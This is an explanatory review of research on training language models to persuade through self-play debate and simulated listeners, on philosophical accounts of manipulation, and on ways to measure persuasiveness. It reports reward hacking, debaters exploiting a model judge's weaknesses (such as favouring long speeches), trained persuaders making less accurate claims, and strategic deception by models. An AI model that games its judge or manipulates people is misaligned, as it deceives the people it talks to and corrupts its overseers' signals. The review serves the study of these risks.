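# Can language models learn persuasion and manipulation from self-generated dialogue?

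## What does it mean for a language model to learn from its own dialogue?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or word fragment at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They are trained largely on text written by people, but a model can also write its own training text. For example, two copies of a model can debate each other, or a model can try to talk another model out of an opinion, and the developer can then train the model on the transcripts. Self-generated dialogue is conversation that a model writes, alone or with other models, and is then trained on.

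In self-play, a model plays against, or with, a copy of itself and learns from the outcome. Programs have mastered chess and Go this way. The rules of those games determine who won, but arguments have no such rules, so a person or a program has to read the exchange and decide. Most of the difficulties in this subject come from that judgment.

### What pretraining gives and what later training changes

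The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts it to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The internet contains a lot of advertising, preaching, campaigning and arguing, so pretraining has very probably exposed the model to most of the persuasive techniques people use in writing before anyone trains it to win arguments.

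Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then runs on into state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through further training, called post-training, gives the name and the dates of office and stops. Both models had learned the fact, and post-training changed how the model used it in its response.

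Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest post-training method. The developer collects conversations worth copying and trains the model to predict them word by word, much as in pretraining but on a small, selected set. To train a debater, the developer would collect transcripts of good debaters. The model would learn to imitate their speeches, but it wouldn't learn what losing speeches got wrong, because the training set includes only successful ones.

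In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The method suits self-play because nobody has to supply examples to copy or know in advance what a good reply looks like. For the same reason, the model may find a way to score highly that nobody intended, a failure called reward hacking.

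Scoring by people is slow and expensive, so developers can instead use a reward model, a second model they train to predict the score that people or another judge would give a reply. It usually learns from pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one. Lambert points out that the marked reply need not be correct, only better than the other.

Preference optimisation uses the same kind of pairs but no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known version, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a variant of it. Lambert notes that DPO can lower the probability of both replies, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further.

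Best-of-N selection does not train the model that writes the replies. The model drafts several candidates, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees the top one. Without the scorer, the model behaves as it did before.

### One round of self-play

In the simplest form of debate training, a developer instructs one copy of a model, A, to argue for a motion, such as that schools should require uniforms, and a second copy, B, to argue against it. Each writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. A might argue that uniforms spare poorer families from competing over clothes, and B that they are a compulsory expense. Each then reads the opposing speech and answers it. A judge, which may be a person but in these experiments is usually another language model, reads all four speeches and reports which side made the better case and with what confidence. If the judge reports 70 per cent for A, that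 figure is used as the reward, and training makes speeches like A's more likely and speeches like B's less likely. Both speakers are the same model, so the next debate is between two copies of the slightly changed model, and the process repeats over many motions.

The procedure as described has a flaw. If uniforms are easier to defend, A's speeches win whatever their quality, and the model learns which side to take. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, avoided this by comparing two speeches for the same side of the same question. They scored each speech by continuing the debate to its end and recording the judge's confidence, then used a modified DPO to favour the speech that had done better. They had first fine-tuned their model, a small one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),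 on transcripts of human debaters and of GPT-4, so it had not taught itself to debate from scratch.

Without copy B, the exercise becomes consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an answer with no opponent. Alternatively, instead of arguing, B can be a simulated listener, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded, such as a parent who dislikes uniforms. The reward then depends on how much B's view changes.

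### What the score adds

No parent, pupil or teacher takes part in the debate about uniforms. Every word of it came out of the model, so a developer who trained on all the transcripts alike, winners and losers together, would be handing the model text that it could already write. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, turn this intuition into a bound. They start from a standard result, the data processing inequality, by which no processing of data can create new information about the data's source. Let $X$ be what the model ought to learn about (here, what moves an audience), $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds, and $S$ a signal from outside, such as a judge's verdicts. Then

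$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The last term is whatever the verdicts reveal about audiences that the model did not already contain. With no scorer it vanishes, and a round of practice can at best leave the model knowing as much as before.

The training signal also has to come from outside the training loop. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts while the replies it judged stayed the same. The judge accepted fewer replies in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although each critique looked reasonable on its own. A judge that is frozen during training cannot drift in this way.

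Unscored practice can still help. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and Baraniuk (2026) found that base models can improve after fine-tuning on their own text, sampled without a prompt, teacher or score. A model's own output worked best, and output from an unrelated model family worked much less well. They conclude that such training amplifies what the model already knows. This is compatible with the bound, which limits what a model contains but not how readily the model uses it. Unscored debating might improve a model's speeches in the same way, but it could not teach the model anything new about which speeches would persuade a parent.

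A score adds only information the scorer already has. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on its own data after a verifier has filtered it. The model improves at first but eventually converges on the verifier's knowledge, so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. The theory covers simple statistical models, and experiments with language models support it only qualitatively. Still, it suggests that a model that practises persuasion long enough with one judge will learn that judge's preferences.

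### Judges, simulated listeners and people

It is therefore more informative to sort the experiments by who or what does the scoring than by training method.

In one group of studies, a model acts as judge. Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates, so some human judgement was indirectly involved. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports debates over difficult mathematics questions, judged by a frozen model (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback).

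In other experiments, the score comes from a simulated listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters learned by reinforcement learning to shift the views of a listener model with 8 billion. It became much more persuasive to that listener but remained less persuasive than frontier models, the most capable systems of the time. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses 120 scenarios in five domains. After each turn, it generates the listener model's visible reply and also probes the model for its state of mind.

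A handful of studies use human reactions as the score. They are not self-play, so they are useful mainly as a comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's belief. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on existing arguments for which earlier researchers had recorded readers' agreement before and after reading.

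Despite its title, *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) fits none of these groups. Its reasoning stage gives the model a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Persuading a judge of a falsehood would earn no reward at this stage, so the method trains reasoning, and a gain from it is not evidence about persuasion.

### Skill that prompting elicits and skill that training adds

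A model that argues better after training may have learned something new, or it may only be using abilities it already had from pretraining. Prompting alone can bring out a good deal of that existing ability. Hackenburg and colleagues had models discuss political issues with British adults under different instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.60 points, 27 per cent more, with no additional training.

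Lambert calls the general idea the elicitation theory of post-training, and compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis that a team builds on over the season. One small open model's average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. He doubts that the theory holds when post-training uses a large share of the compute, as it now does in the leading reasoning models, but expects it to remain right for lighter post-training. Many persuasion experiments are light by that standard, with models of 3 or 8 billion parameters. By his reasoning, elicitation is the first explanation to rule out when such an experiment shows a gain.

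To show that a model learned from its own dialogue, a study has to test the same model before and after training, under the same instructions. Ideally, the untrained model also gets the best available prompt, since otherwise a sentence of advice might have produced the same gain. The study should test the model on judges, listeners or people who did not supply the reward. The policy in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also worked on listeners absent from its training, although those listeners were still models.

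People shift their answers a little when asked the same question twice, so a persuasion study needs a control group. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the attitudes of 835 Americans on ten political issues before and after reading a text. Readers of GPT-4's personalised arguments moved by 0.055 on the study's scale, about the same as readers of a neutral text, who moved by 0.056. The fine-tuned models moved readers further than the neutral text did. A model fine-tuned on conspiracy websites moved its readers by 0.103, and further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised this to 0.178, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. A last stage of IPO brought it to 0.185. That increase is indistinguishable from no gain, though the study cannot exclude a small one, and the preference pairs came from the same arguments as the fine-tuning. The researchers did not preregister the study, and because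 the persuasion training started from a model fine-tuned on conspiracy websites, the result may not carry over to an ordinary chat model.

Even a well-controlled gain in persuasiveness may not mean that the model writing the replies has learned anything. When Hackenburg and colleagues let their reward model choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, open models became 2.32 points more persuasive. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most successful dialogues added 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from chance. The first procedure is best-of-N selection, which relies on what the reward model has learned about persuasion and leaves the model that writes the replies unchanged.

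### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim that a self-play experiment can support is that the model wins more often before the judge used in training. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with a round-robin tournament among successive versions of their model, in which every pair debated each question twice, swapping sides. A higher win rate shows that the training worked, which is the expected result because the training optimises for winning over that judge.

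A stronger claim is that the model wins by sound argument. The alternative is judge exploitation, in which the speaker raises its reward by taking advantage of the judge's errors. Whether that also counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Before fine-tuning, the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was defending the right answer only half the time. One test is whether the judge gets more questions right as the debaters get better at winning. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with debate, while consultancy showed no such trend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports a benefit from debate, but says that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome unless the designers restrict the players, for example with the 150-word limit used in its experiments.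 This kind of test requires questions with known answers, such as those in a reading-comprehension exercise. The motion on school uniforms has no known answer, so a researcher would have to check the speeches claim by claim.

Outside the laboratory, the most important claim is that gains learned against models transfer to human audiences. In *Must Read*, a survey of computational persuasion, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) warn that language models may not respond to influence in the same ways as humans. A speech refined through practice against a model judge might rely on cues that don't persuade a parent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made their systems more persuasive to people also made the systems' statements less accurate, so a model could fail the test of sound argument and still change people's minds.

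## When does persuasion become manipulation?

Suppose a model practises on a simulated listener until it can change the mind of a parent who dislikes school uniforms. It may have learned to explain its case better, or to frighten her, flatter her or wear her down. Most people would call some of these tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about which ones count and why. A researcher has to take a position on this before measuring manipulation.

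### Two uses of the word persuasion

Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" only for rational persuasion, which means offering people reasons they can evaluate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any influence on belief or action that the target could in theory resist, which excludes coercion. In this broader sense, rational persuasion and manipulation are both kinds of persuasion, and one conversation can contain both. The paper gives the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body.

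In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) give a practical reason for the wider usage. A person or model told to change someone's opinion is likely to mix rational and manipulative tactics, so experimenters need a word that covers both. From here on, "persuasion" has this wider meaning.

El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion and manipulation by the text a model produces. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making or their autonomy in it. Neither definition requires the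 model to intend anything, so both are easier to apply to software than most philosophical accounts.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with the example of Irving, who has tried and failed to convince Tonya with reasons to change her plans. He might instead charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, but no simple theory covers them all.

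One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message to drink Coke changes behaviour without any deliberation. Eric Cave has developed a version about appeals to unconscious motives, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses reason, since Tonya can, for example, think about a guilt trip while it is going on.

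A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation, is too broad. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions points toward this definition. It would cover a job applicant who wears a suit to make a good impression at an interview, since one day's clothes reveal almost nothing about how she will work, but hardly anyone would call her manipulative.

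More recent accounts still hold that manipulation is at odds with reason, but no longer require it to bypass anyone's reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for acting, by using her ability to reason. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that it can leave the target's rationality intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones, and that one can't evaluate such accounts until their defenders say which kind matters. For example, misleading someone into doing what is best for her might interfere with her response to the reasons she knows about while bringing her closer to the reasons she really has.

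Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying. This explains why people feel played when they find out. The strongest counterexamples are tactics that nobody hides, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone. His parents know exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is hard to believe of the nagging teenager.

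Other philosophers regard manipulation as trickery. Robert Goodin counts influence as manipulative if it is both deceptive and contrary to the target's presumed will. This is too narrow, because a manipulator can play on someone's emotions without giving her a false belief. Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation more broadly, as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Under these norms, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. Noggle means the norms as the manipulator sees them, while others, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard.

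Pressure is the hard case for Noggle's theory. If Irving says truthfully that he will sulk unless Tonya gives in, she has a true belief about the consequences and perhaps no misplaced emotion, yet this is ordinary emotional blackmail. Noggle has since extended his theory in a 2025 book, whose main elements he discusses in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). He now argues that manipulative pressure works when the target acts against her own better judgement, which is also a mistake. But pressure may not always work this way, since Tonya might reasonably decide that a quiet evening with Irving matters more to her than her plans.

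Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King start from pressure instead. They describe a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. The doctor's pressure goes beyond rational persuasion but falls short of coercion, and they call it manipulation. Pressure doesn't explain every case, since Shakespeare's Iago ruins Othello by trickery, and most philosophers who write about pressure accept that it is only one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, which covers both forms but doesn't explain what they have in common.

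Michael Klenk argues that manipulators share an attitude. They try to influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons for her to do, think or feel as they wish. This fits Iago and the nagging teenager equally well. It also seems to fit the job applicant, who wears the suit for its effect, so the account may be too broad. A salesman who says whatever sells would also be a manipulator, even when his advice happens to be sound and complete. Klenk could accept this, but it would make manipulation impossible to detect from the conversation alone.

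Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any definition will cover every case. Cohen thinks influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as how much it exploits psychological vulnerabilities and how transparent it is. Anne Barnhill's advice, the most useful to an experimenter, is to identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. A researcher can count false claims or attempts to induce guilt without first defining manipulation.

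### Incentive and intent in a trained model

Most of these theories assume a manipulator with a mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what manipulation means when the manipulator is a trained system whose designers may not have wanted it to manipulate anyone. They sort possible definitions by four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

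A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward, or reduces its loss, during training. To find incentives to influence people, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, which shows which quantities affect which others, and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through a person's beliefs or behaviour. When designers train a model with a simulated listener, they deliberately create a similar path by rewarding the model for changing the listener's view. But the listener is another model, so the incentive is to use whatever changes that model's view.

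An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee manipulation, because training may be too short or the model too weak to discover it. A model can also manipulate without being rewarded for winning arguments, by reproducing the tactics of manipulative characters from novels in its pretraining data.

Intent is a harder criterion to apply to language models. Susser and colleagues make it part of their definition of manipulation, and Noggle's account goes further, since it depends on which beliefs the manipulator considers true and which emotions he considers fitting. Jones and Bergen describe a continuing dispute over whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Some philosophers think the models' causal and historical connections to the world are enough, while others argue that the models learn only patterns in the form of language.

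Carroll and colleagues avoid this dispute by defining intent functionally. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". They make no claim about consciousness or moral status. They use the definition to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a manipulative reply that a model produces once through random sampling.

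One possible test comes from work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who roughly define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose that the model flatters parents who dislike uniforms. A researcher could tell it that the next parent distrusts compliments and see whether it tries something else. If it does, it was probably using flattery for its effect. If it goes on flattering everyone, the flattery may be a stylistic habit. A change that appears only after further training would be weaker evidence, because the new reward might have selected different speeches without the model keeping track of what works on whom.

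Jones and Bergen make a similar distinction for deception, calling it strategic when a model can produce true statements if instructions or rewards favour them, but produces misleading ones when those earn more reward. They also list three possible sources of behaviour that looks persuasive or deceptive: examples in the pretraining data, direct reward during fine-tuning, and instructions in the prompt. Of these, only reward could explain behaviour the model learned by practising on its own dialogue. A functional test of intent can't separate these sources, since a model might plan equally well whether its behaviour came from reward or from a prompt.

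Some authors look for the intent elsewhere. Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator needs only to aim at getting her way and be reckless about how she does it. This could apply to a developer who rewards a model for changing minds and takes no care over its methods. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that one can impute intent from the designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects. This may be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it is less useful for finding out what a model has learned, because the developer's intentions can be the same before and after training.

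Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. They think it is probably necessary for manipulation, but they find it hard to say what the person must be unaware of. The parent might know that she is talking to an AI instructed to persuade her, but not that its training favoured speeches that made listeners feel guilty. Asking her afterwards whether she noticed may prompt her to say yes. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it sometimes backfires. It is also unclear what it would mean for a language model simulating a listener to be unaware of an influence.

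### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires estimating what would otherwise have happened and judging what counts as better. On political questions, people usually disagree about what counts as better. Supporters and opponents of uniforms will disagree about whether the parent gained anything by changing her mind.

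El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which results from persuasion, from process harm, which manipulation does to a person's decision-making. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, as when someone follows good advice to eat more healthily and then develops an eating disorder. In their view, rational persuasion causes no process harm, which comes only from manipulative elements. They focus on process partly because outcomes depend so much on circumstances. Encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

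*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He has arguably protected her autonomy overall. It would still have been better to help her honestly, which suggests that something was wrong with his method even though the outcome was good.

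Susser and colleagues also allow that manipulation may be justified. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, but that the benefit might outweigh the harm. So using a model that manipulates people could still be justified on balance, and evidence that they benefited would not rule out manipulation.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose first that the model gives the parent five facts in favour of uniforms and leaves out the cost. She can think about each fact, so nothing has bypassed her reason. For Susser and colleagues, much depends on whether she knows that the model is arguing for one side. If it has presented itself as a neutral adviser, it has hidden from her that it selected the facts. On Noggle's account, the list is manipulative if it is meant to make her believe that uniforms have no drawbacks, even though every sentence is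 true. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of someone who mentions real recent crashes to try to keep another person from boarding a plane.

Jones and Bergen suggest that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation when a speaker presents facts selectively. Even a perfectly rational listener can be open to influence, and theoretical work on Bayesian persuasion studies when this happens. The format also matters. In a debate, the opposing speaker can bring up facts the first speaker left out, and the judge knows that both speakers are partial. Consultancy has no opposing speaker, so the same speech could be fair in a debate but misleading in consultancy.

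The model might instead produce forty claims in a minute, far more than the parent can check. The influence isn't simply hidden, because she can see the claims arriving, but she may not notice that their number is what impresses her. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which arguments use a language or technical vocabulary that the audience can't understand, and they regard this as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The same seems true of the forty claims, since a fact can't work as a reason for someone who has no chance to evaluate it. It is also manipulation on Klenk's account if the speaker doesn't care whether she can follow.

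A model following Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to supply facts and evidence could build a well-supported case or overwhelm its listener with claims, and the size of the opinion change wouldn't show which it had done. A word limit, like the one in the mathematics debates described earlier, leaves less opportunity to overwhelm the listener.

Honest appeals to fear pose the opposite problem, because they can look manipulative. The model might tell the parent a true, upsetting story about a pupil bullied for wearing cheap clothes. If all non-rational influence were manipulation, this story would be manipulative, and so would graphic warnings about smoking. On Noggle's more plausible account, the story is acceptable if the fear it causes fits the danger, and manipulative if the speaker is using a rare incident to make the parent more afraid than she should be. A researcher therefore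 has to know how common such bullying is, and can't classify the story by its emotional language alone.

El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering as a manipulative strategy, but they accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. They add that a person prone to anxiety may be easier to manipulate through fear, so a speech that informs one person might overwhelm another. Keith Dowding's conditions for good democratic persuasion would rule out appeals to emotions that the speaker doesn't share, though it is unclear how to apply that condition to a language model.

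Finally, suppose the model falsely tells the parent that the uniform shop closes tomorrow. She buys the uniform today and happens to avoid a price rise next week. She is better off than she would have been without the lie, so there is no outcome harm. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so for them the lie is manipulative even though she saved money. Goodin's test gives a less clear result, because she might have wanted to buy early if she had known about the price rise. Anne Barnhill's definition leaves more room for doubt, since it covers only lapses in belief, desire or emotion that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the target's interests. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition applies if the false claim was likely to degrade her decision, and she did base it on a deadline that didn't exist.

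According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. A study that recorded only whether people were satisfied with their choices would therefore miss the problem most philosophers see in the parent's case.

### A more persuasive model may be no more manipulative

These cases make it risky to treat a gain in persuasiveness as a gain in manipulation. Suppose an untrained model moves parents by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and 2 of those points depend on misleading claims. After training, it moves them by 8 points, of which 1 depends on misleading claims, so its persuasiveness has doubled while its manipulative effect has halved. The model could also have stayed at 4 points, with 3 of them now depending on misleading claims, so an unchanged persuasion score is no evidence of safety either.

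Honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in real conversations, because a false claim can make a true one more convincing. Still, showing that training increased manipulation requires examining how the model changes people's minds, as well as how much. The drop in factual accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues observed is a reason to suspect more manipulation, but it isn't proof, because a model that makes more claims may also make more accidental errors. Listeners end up with false beliefs in either case. An increase in manipulative tactics wouldn't prove a larger manipulative effect either, since a model might start flattering its listeners but persuade them entirely with facts.

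The word "manipulation" needs care when the judge is a model or the listener is simulated. If a model judge tends to favour long speeches, a debater that learns to pad its speeches is exploiting a weakness in the judge's decision-making, much as Susser and colleagues describe. But if the judge has no autonomy to lose, the padding does not cause the process harm that El-Sayed and colleagues describe. It could still harm people who share the judge's weakness or rely on its verdicts.

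## How are persuasiveness and manipulation measured?

Researchers can test whether practice has made a model better at changing a parent's mind by asking readers how convincing its speeches sound, having another model judge them, or trying them on simulated or real parents. Most experiments on self-generated dialogue use models to measure persuasion. But a gain on one measure often doesn't appear on another, so the strength of a claim about persuasion depends on how it was measured.

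### Ratings and win rates

The weakest measure is a rating of how persuasive a text seems. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, trained a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of texts. Such a score can show that a rewrite made a speech sound more persuasive, but not that the speech changed anyone's mind. For example, a parent might admire a speech in favour of school uniforms and still oppose them.

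Readers also disagree about which arguments are good. In an experiment in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the same pair of arguments made the same choice only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A model judge matched the majority's choice 72 per cent of the time, so it was a reasonable guide to what most raters preferred, but the average majority included only 65 per cent of them.

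Win rates replace the rating with a contest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as how often the judge picks its answer, so 0.5 means that the two sides are equally persuasive. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, combines many such results into one number per player. In the usual version, a player rated $R_A$ beats a player rated $R_B$ with probability

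$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

Both numbers measure a model relative to its opponents and its judge. A debater that beats its earlier self 64 per cent of the time may have shifted the judge's opinion a lot or hardly at all, and its arguments may be no sounder than before.

### Simulated listeners

Researchers can measure persuasion by recording a simulated listener's opinion before and after a conversation and seeing how much it changed. The test is easy to repeat and allows experiments that would be unethical with people, such as attempted fraud. But the results apply to people only if the simulated listener's opinion changes when a person's would.

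Early results from using models to measure persuasiveness were discouraging. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had people rate their support for claims before and after reading an argument, then tried to reproduce the experiment with models. The models' scores did not correlate well with the human results. The researchers suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with what they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argued that only changes in real people's attitudes could measure persuasiveness reliably.

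Those experiments used models that are now old, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The study matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and had the models play the person who had posted. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18.

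A missing delta may only mean that nobody read the reply, and such errors in the data would make any listener look worse. But they would not easily explain why people were more likely to change their minds when a reply went beyond the vocabulary of the original post, while models favoured replies that stayed close to it.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary model playing the listener can be swayed by repetition alone. The paper tested a persuader that offered no arguments and simply repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. This persuader ranked second of six, ahead of four frontier models. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the listener by 89 points on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one.

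Moore and colleagues also built a listener that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. Repetition ranked last with this listener. But the new listener was barely better than the ordinary one at predicting what real people ended up believing (an average error of 0.143 against 0.145), and this comparison used 76 people and a single proposition. The ranking of the frontier models also depended on the listener, so a developer who tests with only one listener could choose the wrong model.

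Some evidence supports using model judges. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for real debates distinguished well between replies that had changed someone's view and replies that hadn't. The judge apparently saw the person's reaction, since the researchers left out the equivalent score for counselling conversations with no follow-up from the patient. Recognising a change of mind from the person's reaction is probably easier than predicting one.

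Research on simulated participants in other kinds of experiment is also mixed. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares simulations with published human findings. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites a more favourable comparison by Ashokkumar and colleagues, in which models' predictions correlated strongly with the human effects but overstated their size. Simulations may therefore help researchers decide which speeches to test on people first, even when they are poor at estimating how much those speeches will persuade people.

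Automated tests also rank models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, using the same simulated listener and judge wherever a test needed them. Seven models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25 for all 15 models and zero for the five most capable, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

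Tests of persuasiveness can measure a model's willingness to persuade as well as its ability. In a task that asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. If training raises a model's score on such a task, researchers have to check whether the model has become more persuasive or only more willing to argue for false claims.

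### Changes in people's attitudes

Studies with people usually measure persuasiveness by asking participants for their opinion before and after a conversation and comparing the change with that of a control group. For example, 400 parents might rate their support for school uniforms from 0 to 100. Half would then talk to a model that argues for uniforms, while the other half read an unrelated text, and all of them would rate their support again.

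| Group (invented data) | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the model | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Read an unrelated text | 41 | 44 | +3 |

The effect of the conversation is the difference between the two changes:

$$(52 - 40) - (44 - 41) = 9 \text{ points.}$$

Without the control group, the researcher would have credited the model with all 12 points, including 3 that parents would probably have moved anyway.

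The estimate is also uncertain, because individuals vary a lot. If their changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the effect with 200 parents in each group is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{200} + \frac{25^2}{200}} = 2.5 \text{ points,}$$

and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 14.

The choice of control matters too. The Anthropic researchers used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers hardly changed their minds. This shows that people weren't answering at random, but they have much firmer views about the freezing point of water than about the regulation of AI companions, one of the topics in the main experiment. A neutral text, like the one Dalmiere and colleagues used, would give a better idea of how much opinions on such topics drift by themselves.

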